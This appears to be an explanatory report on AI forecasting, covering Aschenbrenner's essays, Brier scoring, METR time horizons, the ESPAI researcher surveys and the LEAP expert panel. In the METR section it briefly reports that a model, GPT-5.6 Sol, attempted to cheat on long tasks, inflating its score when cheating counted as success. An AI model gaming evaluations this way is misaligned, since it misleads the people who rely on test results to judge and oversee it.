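# Who Understands Where Frontier AI Is Heading: Researchers, AI Companies and Policymakers

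## What it means to understand where AI is heading

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whether or not the public can use them yet. A few companies train these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models have improved quickly, and governments, investors and researchers want to know what the next few years will bring. They disagree about that and about who is in a position to know: the people who build the models, the academics who study them, forecasters with a good record on other subjects, or nobody.

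Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI employee, wrote in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that "perhaps a few hundred people" had situational awareness, "most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs". He counted himself among them. Fortune (2025) explained that he meant a grasp of how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive, and of what was at stake if the United States fell behind. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can. AI researchers normally use "situational awareness" to mean a model's awareness of its own circumstances.

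He believed this group because, he wrote, its members had "trusted the trendlines" and so had foreseen the advances of the previous few years. He left open whether they were right about the next few. To project the trendlines forward, he estimated that the computing power used for frontier models was growing by half an order of magnitude a year, or about threefold, and that better algorithms contributed a similar gain. Multiplied together, these made a tenfold gain every year. He added the gains from turning chatbots into agents and concluded that a jump as big as the one from OpenAI's GPT-2 to its GPT-4 was due by 2027, which made AGI by that year "strikingly plausible".

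Anyone could have drawn those lines. Aschenbrenner wrote in a closing note that the essays were based on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip, so his claim depends less on secrets than it first seems to. He also has a financial stake in the outcome, because in 2024 he founded Situational Awareness LP, an investment adviser that looks for the companies AI will help and the ones it will hurt. That gives him a reason to want people to believe him, but also a strong reason to want to be right.

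### Access, inference and attention

The claim conflates three things that a person can have separately: access to unpublished facts, skill at predicting the future from facts, and attention to the subject.

An insider works for an AI company and can see its unpublished results. For example, an engineer who maintains the data pipeline for a model months from release might know test scores that no outsider knows. But she may never have written down the probability of an event and later checked it against what happened, and she may be too absorbed in the pipeline to think much about 2030.

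The psychologist Philip Tetlock popularised the term "superforecaster" for people who did best in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions such as elections and wars. They have shown that they can turn scattered public facts into good probabilities, but they could have earned that record without seeing the inside of an AI company or following AI at all. Researchers often compare them with domain experts, whom they choose for their knowledge of the subject, regardless of their forecasting record.

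A parliamentary aide who reads about every new model on the day it comes out gives AI plenty of attention, but he has no private information and no evidence that his hunches are any good.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, gives a reason to doubt that access makes the other two unnecessary. People with similar training, in the same organisations, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk, so something other than the data must explain their disagreement. But skill cannot make up for missing facts. Better algorithms may matter more to progress than bigger computers, and as Sarma and colleagues point out, outsiders will struggle to forecast them if the companies keep the techniques to themselves.

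The distinction matters because each shortage has a different remedy. If governments lack facts, companies can disclose more, but that will do little to help officials who cannot interpret the information and won't help those who do not read it.

### How to judge a forecast

Many AI forecasts come from groups, and a group's forecasts are usually summarized by their median, which has half of the answers above it and half below. Suppose five people forecast the year of some milestone, and their answers are 2028, 2030, 2035, 2050 and 2100. The median is 2035, but the average is about 2049 because one person said 2100. The median is less affected by extreme answers, but it doesn't show how much people disagree, since it would also be 2035 if all five had said 2035.

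Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 10% to each of a hundred events, about ten of them should happen. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Someone who knows that it rains on three days in ten, and forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning, is well calibrated but doesn't help people decide which days to take an umbrella.

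The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, penalizes both faults. In its simplest form, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. For an event that happens, a forecast of 10% scores (1 − 0.10)², or 0.81.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
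|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 25% | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Under this rule, forecasters worsen their expected score if they exaggerate or hedge. If the true chance of an event is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when *p* equals *q*. The second term comes from chance, and no amount of skill can reduce it.

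Because of that luck, we can learn little about forecasters' skill from one event. Suppose an event has a true chance of 10%, and Ana says 10% while Ben says 50%. Over many such events, Ana has the lower average score, 0.09 to Ben's 0.25, so she is much the better forecaster. But one time in ten the event happens, and then Ana scores 0.81 and Ben scores 0.25, which makes Ben look better.

More questions help if they are separate. If Ana and Ben forecast ten unrelated events of this kind, Ben beats Ana only if four or more of them happen, which has a chance of about 1.3%. But if all ten depend on a single trend, so that either all of them happen or none do, Ben's chance of winning is 10% again, the same as with one question.

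AI questions are close to that second case. If models in general improve faster than expected, scores on mathematics, coding and science tests will all tend to be higher than forecast. A forecaster who is too low on all three, or right on all three, may therefore have made just one mistake or one lucky guess about the overall pace of progress.

A forecast that AGI will arrive in 2035 also can't be given a Brier score yet, and Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Even in 2035, people might disagree about whether AGI had arrived. Forecasting platforms deal with this by setting concrete criteria in advance. These criteria are usually narrower than what people mean by AGI, and so easier to meet, which probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions.

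### Benchmarks and the time horizon

Many AI forecasts are about benchmarks because a forecast needs an answer that people can check. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI models. The question "Will any model score above 80% on this test by 31 December?" has an answer that both sides will accept.

Benchmarks become less informative over time. Sarma and colleagues record that scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects, rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% by 2024, compared with roughly 90% for human experts. After that, the test could measure little further progress. Leading benchmarks often reach this point within two years of release. Test questions also leak into training data, and developers who know that a benchmark matters may train models to score well on it rather than to improve the ability it is meant to measure.

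The time horizon is an attempt at a scale that does not run out at 100%. It comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and it states a model's ability as a length of task in skilled human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is

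*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

where *t* is the human time for the task and *β* sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the formula gives one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon comes off the same curve and is shorter.

People often misread this number. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours, and the model usually finishes them much faster. The 50% success rate is an average over tasks of that length, so the model's chances on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The person in the comparison is also new to the project. METR suggests thinking of a new hire or a freelancer, since someone who already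 knew the code would be quicker.

METR's time horizon trend looks more reliable for forecasting than its estimates for individual models. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift a single model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more capable people, a bias that could change the doubling time.

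Equal steps on the chart may not be equal steps in difficulty, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

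A model's test score can depend heavily on the scoring rules. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model tried to cheat more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the model's long-task score is 11.3 hours if the cheating attempts count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes.

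The tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can usually check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data OpenAI and Google published on their staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR had warned that its tasks were cleaner than real jobs, so a gap in this direction is unsurprising, but its size is a reason to be careful about assuming that an AI with a week-long horizon can do a week of someone's job.

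For example, in January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year. At that rate, the record would reach somewhat under 20 hours by December, but she raised her median to 24 in case growth had sped up. She gave a 20% chance to a horizon below about 15 hours and a 20% chance to one above about 40. On the question of whether any model would exceed 40 hours, her Brier score would therefore be 0.64 if one did and 0.04 if none did.

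Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026) abandoned the forecast as too low in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR had measured a new model at about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours because it had so few tasks long enough to test the model. Her new guess was over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it. In November, METR released a new set of tasks with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week (about 40 hours), and that most of the human times in the new set are estimates. Whether Cotra scores 0.64 or 0.04 could depend on how METR estimated the length of a few tasks.

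### Why governments need to know who understands

Unlike forecasters, officials usually can't wait for the outcome. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which over 100 experts helped to prepare, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. A government that acts early may lock in rules that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Until that data arrives, much depends on whose judgement the government relies on.

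Understanding where AI is heading often depends on information from the companies. One of the most useful early signs of rapid change would be AI R&D acceleration, in which AI speeds up AI research, and Sarma and colleagues judge that the companies are best placed to track it. Outside inspection only partly reduces this dependence. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence METR had found most informative because Anthropic removed it.

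AI companies have reasons both to overstate and to understate progress. The firms that invest most in AI often announce the earliest dates for AGI, and early dates help to justify the spending. The same firms may prefer not to disclose how much AI has sped up their own research, because they fear regulators, bad publicity or competitors. An official therefore can't correct for the bias just by adding a few years to the companies' forecasts, because on some questions they may understate progress.

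## What surveys of AI researchers have found

Aschenbrenner thought that a few hundred people understood where AI was heading. Surveys collect the views of a much larger group, the researchers who publish on AI. Those views are worth knowing even if they turn out to be wrong. But researchers qualify for an invitation to these surveys by publishing papers. They don't need access to unpublished results, a forecasting record or a particular interest in where the field is going.

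### How a survey produces a date

The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace leads at the research group AI Impacts. Grace's team writes to everyone who published at leading venues and whose contact details it can find, rather than choosing experts by reputation. In 2016 and 2022 the venues were two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 the team expanded the survey to six venues and contacted about 20,000 researchers, of whom 2,778 responded.

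AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the methodology puts that response rate at 15%, which compares well with other large surveys. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys that suggests a rate of about 10% for mailings of that size, and another large survey of AI researchers got 4% in 2025. AI Impacts offers participants $50 for about 15 minutes' work and sends many reminders. In 2022 the reminders roughly doubled the response rate, from 8% or 9% to 17%.

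Some respondents give the years by which they think an event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened, and others give their probabilities for three fixed dates. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes fitting a smooth curve to each person's three points and then combining the curves. The headline date is the year in which the combined curve reaches 50%.

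Both steps involve judgement, and the second can move the date a lot. Suppose two of five researchers are certain that some milestone will arrive by 2035, while the other three give it a 20% chance by 2040 and a 50% chance by 2050. The median of their 50% dates is 2050. Averaging the five probabilities for 2040 instead gives (100 + 100 + 20 + 20 + 20) / 5, or 52%, so the combined curve passes 50% at least ten years earlier.

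### Dates for human-level AI

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an early poll, whose results first appeared in 2014. The median respondent gave "high-level machine intelligence" a 50% chance of arriving around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

ESPAI uses the same phrase, usually shortened to HLMI, for the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In the 2016 survey, the combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061. The 2022 survey put that date at 2060. Fourteen months later, after ChatGPT had been released, the 2023 survey put it at 2047, 13 years earlier. The 2023 respondents also gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027.

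AI Impacts ran the newest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The writer Benjamin Todd reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that over 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences took part, and that their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to one such problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The survey's 21-month delay is a serious drawback in a field where forecasts had just shifted by 13 years in fourteen months, and its answers predate most of the models in use in late 2026. LEAP, a newer panel that surveys its members repeatedly, is better suited to learning what researchers currently think.

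### Two questions that should agree

ESPAI also asks about "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents give far later dates for this. The dates below for the 2016 survey come from *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), an article by the writer and psychiatrist Scott Alexander in the magazine *Asterisk*, and those for later surveys follow from the figures in Sarma and colleagues.

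| Round | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Occupations are made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI), they can also do every occupation (full automation). Full automation therefore can't come after HLMI, though it could come a little before, since some tasks are not part of anybody's job. A person who gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 should give full automation at least a 50% chance by then. In the 2023 round, the combined forecast for full automation did not reach 50% until 2116.

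The question about full automation is when the machines *could be built*, so the decades that firms and regulators can take to adopt a working technology shouldn't affect the answer. Sarma and colleagues nevertheless explain the later date by saying that full automation needs economic deployment as well as capability. Some respondents may have read the question the same way, in which case part of the gap comes from misreading.

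*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that some participants got the HLMI question and others got the one on full automation, so individual researchers did not contradict themselves. But AI Impacts assigns the questions at random, so the two groups should hold similar views, and chance is a poor explanation for a gap of about 70 years or more in three consecutive rounds.

The order of the questions may explain more of the difference between answers about occupations and answers about tasks. The question about full automation comes at the end of a series about particular occupations, including "AI researcher", which respondents skipped more often than any other. Somebody who has just thought about what it would take to replace a colleague may find automating "every occupation" more daunting than automating "every task", which is abstract enough to accept without objection.

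In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suspected that respondents were choosing not to think too hard about the question. Taken literally, the two dates mean that machines will do everything better than people, including AI research, two human generations before they can do every job. Alexander's similar but kinder explanation is that many of these experts had built a computer vision program or helped robot arms to assemble cars, and may never have considered the question in these terms before taking the survey. AI Impacts' own data fit this explanation, since only 10.3% of respondents in 2023 said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs.

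The survey doesn't show whether the HLMI date or the full automation date better reflects what respondents believe. The later date, for full automation, may be the better guide, since the people who gave it had at least been thinking about concrete jobs. The gap between the two dates suggests that most respondents had no settled date in mind and made one up on the spot.

Smaller inconsistencies suggest the same. In 2016, some researchers estimated when AI would have a 50% chance of mastering an image classification task, and they said 2020. Others estimated the chance that it would do so by 2026, and they also said 50%, although the six extra years should have made it higher.

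Yet people usually quote the HLMI date. The preliminary write-up *2022 AI expert survey results*, which put it at 2059, acknowledged that leaving out the full automation answers biased the result. Adamczewski combines both sets of answers, which inevitably gives a later date than HLMI alone. Changes between rounds are easier to defend than the dates themselves, because AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) kept nearly all the wording the same. Any bias from the wording was also present in 2022, so the 13-year shift in the HLMI date probably reflects a real change of mood among researchers. The full automation date also came forward that year, by 48 years.

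### Who answers

A survey suffers from selection bias when the people who answer differ from the people it is supposed to represent. The usual worry about ESPAI is that researchers who fear AI are more willing to take part. If so, the survey would exaggerate how dangerous the field thinks AI is, and perhaps how soon researchers expect powerful systems.

Self-selection can have a large effect on survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used a question adapted from ESPAI to ask the audience at a Harvard event for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment. The median answer before the event was about 50%, compared with 5% among ESPAI's respondents in 2023. The paper attributes much of the difference to who chose to attend, but the question was also worded slightly differently and asked more than two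 years later.

AI Impacts tries to prevent this by keeping the invitation vague. In 2023 it described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Extinction first came up on the third page of questions, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end of the survey, so few people can have quit when they saw it.

The views of the 85% who didn't respond can only be inferred. Half of the respondents put the risk at 5% or more, but they make up only 7.5% of the people invited. The best evidence about the nonrespondents comes from the respondents with the least interest in the subject. AI Impacts looked separately at people who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They had no obvious reason to take part in order to raise an alarm, and their median estimate was also 5%. This doesn't prove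 that the nonrespondents agree, but it makes it unlikely that a core of worried researchers produced the result.

Asking people why they declined to respond has been less useful. In 2024, AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link where they could explain their reasons. Out of tens of thousands of people, 12 did, and two of them said they objected to the consequences they expected from such research.

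These checks mostly concern risk. The clearest evidence of bias in the timing forecasts is demographic. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were only 84% as likely as average to respond, and those who did respond expected HLMI sooner. A more representative sample would therefore have given a somewhat earlier date, whereas critics fear that the sample made the date too early.

ESPAI invites only researchers who have published at the six venues, so it would miss insiders who work on unreleased models and publish nothing there, even if everyone invited responded. It does reach people in industry, but it will tend to miss those whose employers are the most secretive.

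### How the milestone forecasts turned out

Forecasts for 2047 can't be checked yet, but ESPAI also covers 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay, and the forecast dates for some of these have passed. Alexander graded those forecasts in June 2023 and judged that the 2016 respondents had got progress "just right". Six milestones came earlier than their median forecast and six came later. Only one, beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, fell outside their 90% range. The 2022 respondents seemed to do very badly on the same milestones.

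| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Achieved, by Alexander's grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not by June 2023 |
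| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not by June 2023 |
| Prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | Not by June 2023 |

Nine milestones came earlier than the 2022 forecasts and none came later. The poker program Pluribus had beaten champions three years before the survey, but respondents still put that milestone at 2027, perhaps because they assumed that a question about something already achieved must be a trick. That explanation doesn't apply to the five milestones that, according to the judges, ChatGPT met three months after the survey closed. Respondents had expected those to take between four and ten years. They also predicted the order of the milestones poorly, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual order.

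AI researchers forecast well in 2016 but badly in 2022. Alexander's explanation is that many respondents chose a wait that sounded reasonable, and that in 2016 such waits happened to be about right. A researcher who always says "in about six years" will be right if asked six years before the event and wrong if asked a few months before. Between the two surveys, the forecast for a typical milestone moved back by three years. It would have moved back by six if respondents had kept to the same wait, and not at all if they had kept to the same date. Another sign is that 16 of the 32 median forecasts in his tables for 2022 were exactly five years away, and six more were exactly ten.

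The 2016 survey's record is also weaker than it looks. Alexander calls the grading "hard and subjective", and his own tables are inconsistent. The first lists speech transcription and building a 3D model from video as achieved, while the later ones list both as unmet. If the later tables are right, only four milestones came early instead of six. The errors also followed a pattern. As the newsletter Planned Obsolescence points out, the 2016 respondents expected games and robotics to advance faster than they did, and language and programming to advance more slowly. Because these errors offset each other, the average was good, but it would have been little help to a government that needed to know about language models in particular.

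About half of the milestones were still unresolved when Alexander graded them, including those with the most distant forecast dates. The 2016 respondents expected AI to prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal in 2066. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. The 2016 forecast was therefore about 40 years too late, and the 2022 respondents' forecast of 2037 was 29 years closer.

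## How scientists, industry staff, policy researchers and the public differ

ESPAI surveys only people who publish AI research, so it can't show whether their expectations differ from those of the economists and think-tank staff who advise governments. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to compare such groups. LEAP began in June 2025 and is planned to run for at least three years. About once a month, everyone on the panel gets the same set of questions.

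### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the panel's first three rounds. The 339 experts who completed at least one round were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers, many of them from think tanks such as Brookings, RAND and the Carnegie Endowment. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public also took part.

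The institute wanted experts whom policymakers "would be most inclined to consult". It chose computer scientists by their citations and top-rated conference papers, and economists largely by their publications. It chose industry staff for their work on frontier models or their jobs at heavily funded AI firms, and policy researchers by their employers. Most of the public group had already taken part in long studies for the institute, so they are probably more patient with forecasting questions than most people.

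Experts earn $2,000 for completing a full year of surveys, superforecasters earn $1,000, and members of the public earn $8 per survey. The institute also awards prizes for accuracy, using scoring rules like the Brier score. Each survey has only five or six questions. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, the median superforecaster 90 minutes, and the median member of the public 29 minutes.

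AI company staff were the hardest to recruit. Of the 1,640 industry professionals on the institute's list, 57 took part, compared with 96 of the 881 policy researchers. The industry group grew to 76 after the institute added referrals and re-sorted people by their current employer. Employees of the top AI labs made up 18% of the experts the institute first set out to invite but only 8% of those who responded. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and is strongly interested in AI risk, made up 14% of the invitees and 28% of the respondents.

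The institute corrects for this by weighting the responses. If a group is twice as common among respondents as among invitees, each response from that group gets a weight of about one half. The weights hardly changed the results, which is reassuring, but they can correct only for traits that the institute recorded. Weighting also assumes that the few lab employees who answered represent the many who didn't.

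### Four professions with similar forecasts

Murphy and colleagues compared all six pairs of the four expert groups on 68 forecasts in which a higher or lower figure clearly meant more AI progress. In 32 of the 408 comparisons, the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level, meaning that a gap so large would turn up less than one time in twenty if the two groups held the same views.

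Chance alone should produce about 20 such results. The extra 12 are weak evidence of a real difference, because the 68 forecasts came from only 14 questions, and a group that happened to include a few more optimists would stand out on several forecasts at once. Murphy and colleagues point out that this casts doubt on the popular ideas that economists are sceptical of AI and that AI company employees are unusually bullish.

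The test could still have missed a modest difference between computer scientists and policy researchers, but probably not a very large one. The median expert expected self-driving cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, and the median member of the public expected 12%. With 76 people in each group, the test has at best about an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large between two professions, and it would usually miss one half as large.

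The comparison is less informative about insiders, because only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and some of those 20 presumably had no access to unpublished results.

Forecasts varied far more between individual experts than between professions. Murphy and colleagues asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

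Experts were also unsure of their own forecasts. On many questions they gave a low, a middle and a high figure, with a 25%, 50% and 75% chance that the true value would fall below it. The institute fitted a probability curve to each expert's answers and pooled the curves. The variance of the pooled curve, a standard measure of spread, is the sum of two parts:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

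Among LEAP's experts, 49% of the variation in forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts. Among the public, individual uncertainty accounted for 37%. The split would be exactly even if, for example, one expert thought AI would assist with 10% of working hours, another thought 30%, and each forecast had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Each expert's own variance would be 100, and because their means lie 10 points either side of 20, the variance between them would also be 100.

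An official who consults only one expert therefore misses about half of the spread in expert opinion, even if that expert reports their range of uncertainty honestly. Asking a second economist may also change the answer more than replacing the first with a computer scientist.

### The public and the superforecasters

The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the 68 forecasts and more in 21%, with no significant difference in the rest. For example, the median expert thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, and the median member of the public thought 10%.

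The two groups' forecasts still overlap heavily. Across these forecasts, a randomly chosen expert expects faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58% of the time, ignoring ties. Careless answers don't seem to explain the gap. The institute compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had forecast badly, and neither set consistently expected more progress from AI.

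Superforecasters were closer to the experts. They did not differ significantly in 69% of the forecasts, expected less progress in 26% and expected more in 4%. The pattern was similar in the wave at the end of 2025, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes. The median expert expected the world's largest data centres to have a total capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, and the median superforecaster expected 86.

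Most superforecasters earned the title on geopolitical questions, so their agreement with the experts suggests that a careful person can reach the typical expert view from public information. The superforecasters may also have looked up what experts thought and moved towards it. The two groups can agree and still be wrong. The median expert gave AI a 20% chance of at least substantially helping with a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030, but OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026.

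Most of the experts' forecasts were far more modest than company leaders' predictions. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, and in May he said that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs in the United States to grow by 2% between the start of 2025 and the end of 2030, well below the 6.8% growth implied by the recent trend.

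Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that such claims don't match LEAP's questions exactly. For instance, unemployment in the whole economy could rise while white-collar jobs grew. Their broadest comparison with the leaders, on AI's general abilities, relied on a question that turned out to have a serious fault.

### The disputed question about 2030

The question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. One expert called this scenario "unhinged". When the institute released the paper in November 2025, it reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance.

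The institute, however, had asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The answer is a forecast of a vote share, not the probability of the scenario. A panelist who is sure that the future will be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel will vote for "rapid" should answer 23%. So should a panelist who sees a 23% chance of changes so dramatic that everybody votes for "rapid", and otherwise expects nobody to. They give the same answer, although the first rules out a win for "rapid" and the second gives it a 23% chance.

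Under the institute's scoring rule, the best answer is the average vote share that a panelist expects:

expected share = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

Here *p* is the chance that progress really is rapid, *a* is the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if it is, and *b* is the share that would choose "rapid" if it isn't. A panelist who thinks *p* is 10%, *a* is 80% and *b* is 15% should answer 21.5%, more than twice the probability she gives to rapid progress. When people think an outcome is unlikely, expecting even a few panelists to choose it wrongly can raise their answers well above the probability they give it.

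Critics raised the problem within two weeks of the paper's release. One author at first defended presenting the answers as probabilities, but by early December the institute had corrected the text. The paper now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Asking about votes was sensible because the institute wanted to score the answers, and someone has to judge whether progress was rapid. The panel will do that by voting in 2030.

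The correction fixed the description but not the data, because at least one superforecaster on the panel had read the question as asking for his own probability, and others probably had too. The 23% therefore probably mixes answers to different questions. The public's average for the rapid scenario was 26%. This is one of the few cases where the public seemed to expect more progress than the experts, but misreading could easily explain such a small difference.

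Critics also objected to the choice of scenarios. Even in the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots could unload the dishwasher in some homes. Panelists who expected less progress than this still had to put their answers under "slow". Yet the paper's first release described the slow scenario as progress that would "plateau at close-to-current levels". Some panelists, however, thought AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025.

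This was one of 18 questions, and the similarity between the expert groups doesn't depend on it. The contrast with company leaders is weaker without it, but the jobs forecast and the AGI dates the panel gave in 2026 still support that contrast.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked a better version of the question in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they presented similar scenarios and asked for the probability that a panel of experts would judge each one the best match. Economists gave the rapid scenario 14%, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%. These figures are lower than LEAP's, which is the direction the arithmetic implies, but the wording may not explain all of the drop because different people took part.

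Karger and colleagues also found that disagreement between groups was small compared with disagreement within them. Every group's median forecast for American economic growth in the five years to 2030 was 2.4% or 2.5% a year. The groups differed more when they had to assume rapid AI progress and forecast growth in the late 2040s. Economists expected 3.5% a year, whereas AI industry staff and policy researchers, whom the study combined into one group, expected 5.3%. The economists in this study seem to doubt AI's power to transform an economy more than they doubt its progress.

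The samples were small, however. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts and ended up with 69 economists, 27 people from industry and 25 from policy. Since they usually combined the last two groups, their main results can't show whether industry staff and policy researchers differ.

### Forecasts from 2026

LEAP's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, covered AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

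Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed. The median answer was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. Panelists then gave the year in which they expected this, assuming that it happened, and the median was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Like the scenario question, this one depends on a future vote, but it avoids that question's fault because panelists estimated the chance of a majority.

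Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Without that assumption, the dates would be later. If one person gave these figures and an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, that person's overall chance of AGI by 2050 would be 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and it would reach 50% only in the late 2050s. The 2023 ESPAI's 50% date for HLMI is earlier, 2047, even though HLMI also covers physical tasks and has to be cheaper than human workers.

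Respondents to the eighth wave also estimated when a model would reach an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. The table shows these answers alongside others from 2025 and 2026.

| Median forecast, unless stated | Survey | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
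|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving share of US ride-hailing trips, 2030 | 2025 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs from drugs discovered with AI, 2040 | 2025 | 25% | 45% | 15% |
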